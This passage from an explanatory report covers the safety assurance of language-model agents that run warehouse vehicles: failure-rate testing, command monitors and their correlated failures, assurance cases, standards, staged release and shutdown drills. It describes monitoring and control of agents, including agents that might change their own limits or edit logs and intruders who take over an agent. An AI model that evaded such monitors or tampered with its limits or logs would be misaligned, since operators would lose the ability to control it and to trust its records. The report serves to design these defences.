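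After an update, the earlier hours are weak evidence, because a new language model may fail in situations that the old one handled. If the operator changes the model every three months, the fleet of 100 collects 146,000 hours per version. Even with no dangerous failures in that time, the operator can claim only that the rate is at most one per 49,000 hours. Keeping the old model for five years would solve the statistical problem, but the operator would miss improvements and perhaps security fixes.

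### What a proof or a simple monitor can add

A proof, such as the one for vehicle 4's braking rule, can cover cases that no test will reach. Software can also check that a small model of the reservation system never gives one aisle to two vehicles, whatever order messages arrive in and even if some are lost or repeated. Neither proof shows that the real floor is dry or that the programmers built what they had modelled, so tests can concentrate on those assumptions.

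A monitor also lets developers test each part against a less demanding failure rate than the whole system must meet. Suppose the planner sends a dangerous command at most once in 100 hours, and the monitor lets through at most one in 10,000 of these commands. If the two kinds of failure are independent, a dangerous command gets through at most once in a million hours.

The operator can check both figures in a reasonable time. Checking the first requires 300 vehicle-hours without a dangerous command, which eight vehicles can complete in less than three working days. Checking the second requires the monitor to stop 30,000 dangerous commands without missing any, which takes about three and a half days on a test bench at one command every ten seconds. Each result has 95% confidence, so the two together have at least 90%. If the operator changes the language model, it has to repeat the first test,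 but not the second as long as the new model produces the same kinds of dangerous command.

The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the planner and the monitor fail independently. Glare might mislead the inspection agent and also blind the vehicle's scanner. If the monitor fails in one of every 100 situations in which the planner sends a dangerous command, the combined failure rate rises to one in 10,000 hours, a hundred times the rate first calculated. Sending random commands on a test bench would never reveal this. Testers have to recreate the glare, the wet floor and the power cut, and send the dangerous commands under those conditions.

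## Making the assurance case and releasing in stages

The warehouse operator now has a hazard analysis, proofs, test records and a list of successful attacks. Someone has to use this material to decide whether the vehicles may drive among people. An assurance case organises the material to show which evidence supports which claim and where support is missing.

### Claims, evidence and reasons for doubt

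A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "vehicle 4 stops before it reaches a person". The context is the set of conditions under which the claim should hold. The argument explains why smaller claims are enough to support a larger one, and evidence supports the smallest claims directly. Engineers often draw these parts as boxes and arrows in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), but plain text also works.

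A good case also records the known reasons for doubt. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) calls these defeaters and describes eliminative argumentation, a method that builds confidence in a claim by removing them one at a time. Suppose the evidence for the claim about vehicle 4 is 300 trials in which it stopped for a dummy. One defeater might contradict the claim itself, such as the vehicle hitting a dummy in a demonstration last week. Another might weaken the evidence, such as the dummies having worn brighter clothes than the staff do. A third might leave the evidence intact but show that it doesn't establish the claim, such as the floor having been dry in every trial. Each needs a different response, and more trials of the same kind would not resolve any of them.

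### The top of the warehouse case

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | The vehicles, drones and doors are acceptably safe for everyone in the building, whether a fault, a mistake or an attack starts the danger |
| Context | Eight vehicles carrying up to 400 kg at up to 2 m/s, or 1.4 m/s where the floor may be wet and people may be near; three drones; named versions of every model, prompt and controller |
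| Meaning of "acceptably safe" | At most one dangerous accidental failure per million vehicle-hours; an intruder with one agent's valid key cannot send a vehicle into an occupied aisle or lock anyone in |
| Argument | The analysis found the important hazards, a safeguard controls each one, and no agent can disable a safeguard |

The example assumes a limit of one failure per million hours. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) suggests deriving such limits from an existing system, from standards or from people who know the work. The operator could start with the warehouse's injury record from before it had agents.

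The next level has one branch for each hazard. The table shows the branch for a vehicle moving in an aisle while a person is there.

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reservation system never gives an aisle to people and a vehicle at once | A software check of every order in which messages can arrive | The program may differ from the model that engineers checked | Fault injection on the real program |
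| A person who walks in closes the aisle | Timed tests at every entrance | The sensors share a power supply | A silent sensor closes its aisle |
| The vehicle stops before it reaches a person | A proof of the braking rule and trials with dummies | On a wet floor, the scanner's 4 m range is too short at 2 m/s | The lower speed limit |
| An intruder with one agent's key cannot disable these safeguards | Two weeks of attacks | Nobody attacked through the technicians' tablet | None yet, so the claim stays open |

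If the safety and security teams wrote separate cases, the last row could easily be left out. The safety team might assume that every reservation request comes from the traffic agent, while the security team covers stock data and never tests that assumption. A joint case would list forged requests and lost messages under the same hazard, because both can put a vehicle in the wrong aisle. ASD's ACSC recommends analysing the safety and security of agents together, using STPA.

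The two kinds of cause still need different evidence. Failure rates are suitable evidence for faults such as a broken cable, but not for attacks. For attacks, the case should assume that an intruder has taken over one agent and show that nobody gets hurt as a result. Security measures belong in the same branches because they can also cause hazards. For example, an expired certificate could strand a vehicle in front of a fire exit.

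The case rests on the safeguards and does not claim that the traffic agent chooses safe routes. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that tests alone can't assure such an agent, because nobody can list all its possible failures in advance. It cites a benchmark on which none of 16 popular agents scored above 60% for safety. Those scores are a good reason to rely on the safeguards, although they don't predict how an agent will behave in a warehouse.

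### AMLAS, SACE and UL 4600

The University of York publishes two free methods for building assurance cases. AMLAS covers a single machine-learning component, and SACE covers the whole autonomous system and its surroundings. UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products, first published in 2020 with driverless cars in mind. Its lead author was Philip Koopman.

| | AMLAS | SACE | UL 4600 |
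|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | One machine-learning component | The system, its environment and their interactions | The whole product, including how its maker manages safety |
| Form | Six stages with reusable arguments | Eight stages with reusable arguments | Topics that a case must cover, including common mistakes |
| Best use in the warehouse | The model that looks for people in drone images | Vehicles, staff and aisles together | A checklist for the assessor, and measurements after release |

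AMLAS takes the system's safety requirements as given and turns them into requirements a model can meet. In its driving example, a car must identify pedestrians when it is 50 metres from a crossing. For the model, this means the box it draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger than necessary in any dimension. Later stages cover training data, training, testing and installation.

This is a lot of work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a complete AMLAS case for a car's emergency brake, reports that the process produces 34 pieces of evidence, so five agents would need 170. An operator that buys a language model couldn't produce some of this evidence, because it can't inspect the supplier's training data. AMLAS also focuses on models that learn from labelled examples before use, which describes a general language model poorly. However, Hawkins and colleagues allow lighter requirements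 where a conventional component provides backup, so the scanner and the reservation system also reduce the paperwork.

Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues updated the system-level method in July 2026 in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), SACE covers where the system will operate, hazardous scenarios, requirements, design, failures and what happens outside the intended conditions. Under SACE, the operator would have to ask what the vehicles do when a contractor leaves scaffolding in aisle 7, which an AMLAS case for the image model could miss.

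UL 4600 lists topics for the maker to address, lets the maker justify leaving some out, and requires an independent assessment. It also calls for indicators that show during operation whether the assurance case's assumptions still hold. It does not set an accident rate that a product must achieve.

For the warehouse, SACE is the best structure for the assurance case, AMLAS suits the image model if the operator trains it, and UL 4600 gives the assessor a second list to check against. Following all three would still leave gaps. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) conclude only that extending conventional methods may partly close the gap between AI-based systems and conventional safety-critical ones.

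### A case that nobody tried to refute

Leveson, who co-wrote the STPA handbook, has criticised safety cases because they invite confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. She wants them to try to show that it is unsafe instead.

The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the safety case had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. The safety case suffered because many of the people involved in preparing it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. An independent adviser endorsed it without properly checking the work.

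Independent challenge, the usual reply to Leveson, does not always correct the bias; the Nimrod had an independent adviser. Challengers also need time, access and a reason to find faults. In the warehouse, they should report to the person who signs the release rather than to the project manager, choose some of the tests themselves and write the opposite case, arguing that the warehouse is unsafe. Their fee shouldn't depend on the result.

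The operator can measure how carefully reviewers read the draft assurance case by hiding deliberate errors in it. Suppose it hides ten, and the reviewers find eight of them along with twelve genuine errors. If genuine errors are equally easy to find, the draft contained about 15 (12 / 0.8), so about three remain. Planted errors are often easier to spot, so the number remaining is probably higher.

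Language models make it easy to get more suggestions about an assurance case. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) explores using them to review assurance cases, and other researchers use them to generate defeaters. But a reviewing model may miss the same problems as the agents it reviews, so it can't replace an independent human reviewer.

### Standards and laws in December 2026

| Document | Status | What it covers | Language-model agents |
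|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Both parts revised in 2025 | Industrial robot arms and the cells around them, including attacks that affect safety | No specific rules |
| IEC 61508 | Second edition from 2010 | Electronic safety functions and how often they may fail | No established way to rate one |
| IEC 62443 | A series with parts of different dates | Security of industrial control systems | No specific rules |
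| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Safety of machines sold or put into service in the EU | AI requirements due by 2 August 2028 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026, most others from 11 December 2027 | Security of connected products and their updates | No specific rules |
| EU AI Act | High-risk duties from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products | Risk management, logs, human oversight, accuracy and security | "Agentic AI" appears in a list of codes for assessors |
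| NIST's work in the United States | Voluntary | AI risk management and security controls | Work on agent security and identity since 2025 |

ISO 10218 would apply if the operator added robot arms. The vehicles come under ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless industrial trucks.

IEC 61508 rates safety functions from level 1 to level 4. For functions in frequent use, the warehouse's limit of one dangerous failure per million hours is the boundary between levels 1 and 2. Engineers can apply the standard to the scanner and the brakes, but it offers no recognised method for rating a language model. Its 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at level 2 and above.

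IEC 62443 divides a plant into zones with controlled connections between them. The vehicle controllers and the reservation system could form one zone and the agents another. These barriers stop commands from unauthorized senders, but not a properly signed message that leads an agent to do something dangerous. CISA and ASD's ACSC point out that international AI standards are mostly written for office IT rather than operational technology.

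In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved most of the technical requirements for AI in machines out of the AI Act and into machinery law, where the European Commission still has to write them. Its Articles 2 and 3 list what the new rules must reflect, including the AI Act's articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents.

The Machinery Regulation will therefore apply for about 18 months before its new AI requirements become mandatory. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) stresses that the general safety requirements apply in the meantime. Manufacturers may also rely on standards written for the AI Act, but those standards are late, which is one reason the high-risk duties were postponed.

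Whether the new requirements will cover the traffic agent depends partly on its design. Under the amended AI Act, a safety component is one that performs a safety function or one whose failure endangers people or property. The traffic agent is intended only to improve performance, which is not a safety function, so it counts as a safety component only if its failure could endanger people or property. Separate safeguards that prevent such harm could therefore also keep the agent outside the definition, though no court has tested this reading.

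The task agent could also fall under the AI Act as a high-risk employment system. From December 2027, it would count as one if it assigned jobs to staff according to their behaviour or personal traits, but not if it only assigned carts to vehicles.

The one mention of "Agentic AI" has little effect here. The category helps describe which AI systems an assessment body is qualified to examine, and the product codes in the same list no longer include machinery.

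In the United States, NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. In 2025, it proposed security controls for single agents and groups of agents, and in early 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation started an initiative on agent standards. This work may help the operator manage keys and permissions, but it doesn't specify how far from a worker a vehicle must stop.

### Who signs, and what forbids release

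ASD's ACSC tells organisations to define in their policies who is legally accountable for an agent and who owns its risks. In the warehouse, the site director should sign, because the director can both pay for repairs and close the building. The safety engineer and the head of security should each have a veto. Suppliers sign for their own components, and the independent assessor attaches an opinion that nobody else may edit. The project manager, who has promised an opening date, shouldn't sign.

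Some findings should forbid release however good the other results are:

- a vehicle entered an aisle with a dummy in it during the final tests
- an agent can change its own limits, switch off a scanner or edit the logs
- someone inside the high-value store could not get out
- an attacker without a valid key moved a vehicle or opened the store
- a doubt about a possible injury has no answer

The technicians' tablet in the draft case falls under the last item, so the warehouse can't open yet. The director could have the tablet tested or remove its access to the vehicles. Without a fixed list, the director could also call the risk low because opening day is close.

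### Four stages of release

ASD's ACSC recommends releasing agents in phases and reducing their access again if they fail. The figures below are for the example and assume 16 working hours a day.

| Stage | Top speed | Area | Vehicles | Who sends routes | Shortest duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 m/s | Two aisles | 2 | The supervisor, on the agent's advice | 10 days |
| 2 | 0.5 m/s | Two aisles | 2 | The traffic agent, within fixed limits | 10 days |
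| 3 | 1 m/s | Half the floor | 4 | The traffic agent, within fixed limits | 7 days |
| 4 | 2 m/s | Whole floor | 8 | The traffic agent, within fixed limits | No higher stage |

Two vehicles need about 60 routes an hour, so at stage 1 the supervisor has about a minute for each. Stage 2 changes only the agent's authority, which makes the cause of any new problem easier to find. Stage 3 changes three things at once to save time, though a more cautious operator would split it into smaller stages.

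To move to the next stage, the fleet must operate for 300 vehicle-hours or a full week, whichever takes longer, without a dangerous command. A command is dangerous if it would have caused a hazard without safeguards. Completing 300 vehicle-hours without one is reasonable evidence that the rate is below one per 100 vehicle-hours. Deliveries per vehicle must also reach 90% of what conventional planning achieved at the same speed, because otherwise the agents add risk without much benefit.

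The operator must limit the number of attempts. A planner that sends one dangerous command every 100 hours on average has a 5% chance of completing 300 clean hours by luck, but a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. With unlimited attempts, it will eventually pass. A new attempt should therefore start only after engineers have found and removed the cause of the last failure.

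The fleet goes back one stage if the planner issues two dangerous commands within 100 vehicle-hours. A planner that issues one such command every 1,000 vehicle-hours has about a 0.5% chance of issuing two or more in any given 100 vehicle-hours. If the rate rises to one every 20 vehicle-hours, the chance is 96%. If a vehicle enters an occupied aisle or a safeguard fails, all the vehicles stop until the signatories agree to a restart.

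Success at one stage is only partial evidence for the next, because a larger fleet has more pairs of vehicles that could collide and a faster vehicle hits harder. Before each increase, the operator should repeat the braking trials on the closed site at the new speed and run the larger fleet in simulation.

The limits on opening the high-value store and on judging whether an aisle is free of people stay the same at every stage.

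### Which evidence expires after a change

An assurance case applies to the versions it names. It should show which evidence depends on which part of the system, because the operator would never finish testing if every change invalidated all the evidence.

| Change | Evidence that expires | Evidence that usually survives | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Rate of dangerous commands, reactions to false messages, errors shared with other agents | Braking proof, scanner trials | 300 vehicle-hours, attacks with signs and messages |
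| Prompt | The same as for a new model | The same as for a new model | The same tests, first in simulation |
| Tool that an agent can use | Permission tests, the list of actions the agent can cause | Braking proof, scanner trials | Hazard analysis of the new actions, attacks through the tool |
| Robot | Stopping distances, scanner coverage, radio gaps | Most tests of the agents' reactions to messages | Closed-site trials |
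| Network | Delays, timeouts, barriers against intruders | Scanner and braking trials | Gap measurements, fault injection, attacks without a key |

ASD's ACSC warns that the results of agent tests can be sensitive to minor changes in meaning, so even a one-word change to a prompt can justify treating it like a new model. The overnight simulation requires few resources, and if it shows no change in behaviour, the signatories could accept fewer hours on the floor.

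A cloud supplier can also replace a model without telling its customers. The contract for the task, inspection and energy agents should guarantee a fixed version and advance notice of changes. Each morning, software on the operator's own server can compare the installed versions with those listed in the assurance case and keep the agents in advisory mode if any differ.

A change can also have legal effects. Under the Machinery Regulation, someone who substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties for it. The AI Act generally exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before its new dates, but only until their design changes significantly. Neither law specifies whether replacing one language model with another counts as such a change.

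### When a security patch can't wait

Suppose the maker of the message broker announces that attackers are exploiting a flaw in it. A patch is available, but repeating all the affected tests takes 14 days. If an unpatched warehouse has a 1% chance of a break-in each day, waiting for the tests means a 13% chance of a break-in. Installing the patch at once might change the timing of messages and cause the hazard that the tests were meant to rule out.

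The operator can avoid part of this choice through system design. If the braking controller doesn't use the broker, a new broker can't affect the braking proof. The Cyber Resilience Act also requires makers to deliver security updates separately from new functions where technically feasible, so there is less to retest.

For the rest, the operator needs a reduced mode that it has tested in advance. It can run all eight vehicles at 1 m/s on fixed routes, with the agents switched off and the reservation system connected directly to the vehicles. This keeps up to half the capacity. Returning to stage 1 would keep only about a sixteenth, because a quarter of the vehicles would run at a quarter of the speed, and a manager facing that loss would be tempted to postpone the patch. With the reduced mode in place, the operator can isolate the broker on Monday, test the patched version overnight with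 hardware in the loop and reconnect the agents in stages.

If the patch causes problems, rolling it back restores the flaw, so the broker has to stay isolated until the maker supplies a better patch.

### Logs, incident reports and a rehearsed shutdown

Investigators need a log that shows what each agent received, which model and prompt it used, what commands it issued and which safeguard was triggered. CISA and ASD's ACSC add that the log should identify the AI separately from any person or machine. The agents must not be able to edit the log, and a second copy should be kept on a computer they can't access.

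Staff should report dangerous commands even when nothing happened, because the release rule counts them. The count gives managers a reason to classify a dangerous command as harmless shortly before the fleet is due to move up a stage, so the safety engineer should classify each reported command and the assessor should check a sample. For serious incidents, ASD's ACSC recommends CAST, a method related to STPA for finding causes across the whole system instead of stopping at the first faulty part.

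The operator should also tell the manufacturer promptly, because manufacturers can't warn anyone about an attack they don't know about. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller report.

The operator should rehearse a shutdown before stage 1, every three months after that, and after any change to the network. In the first drill, someone presses the emergency stop, and every ground vehicle must be at rest within two seconds. In the second, the supervisor orders an orderly stop, and the vehicles have 60 seconds to reach permitted stopping places while the drones land. In the third, staff act as if an intruder controls the traffic agent. They have to cancel the agent's keys, save the logs before restarting anything, and move urgent goods by hand. A stand-in should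 take the regular supervisor's place in at least one drill, because the supervisor may be off duty during a real shutdown.
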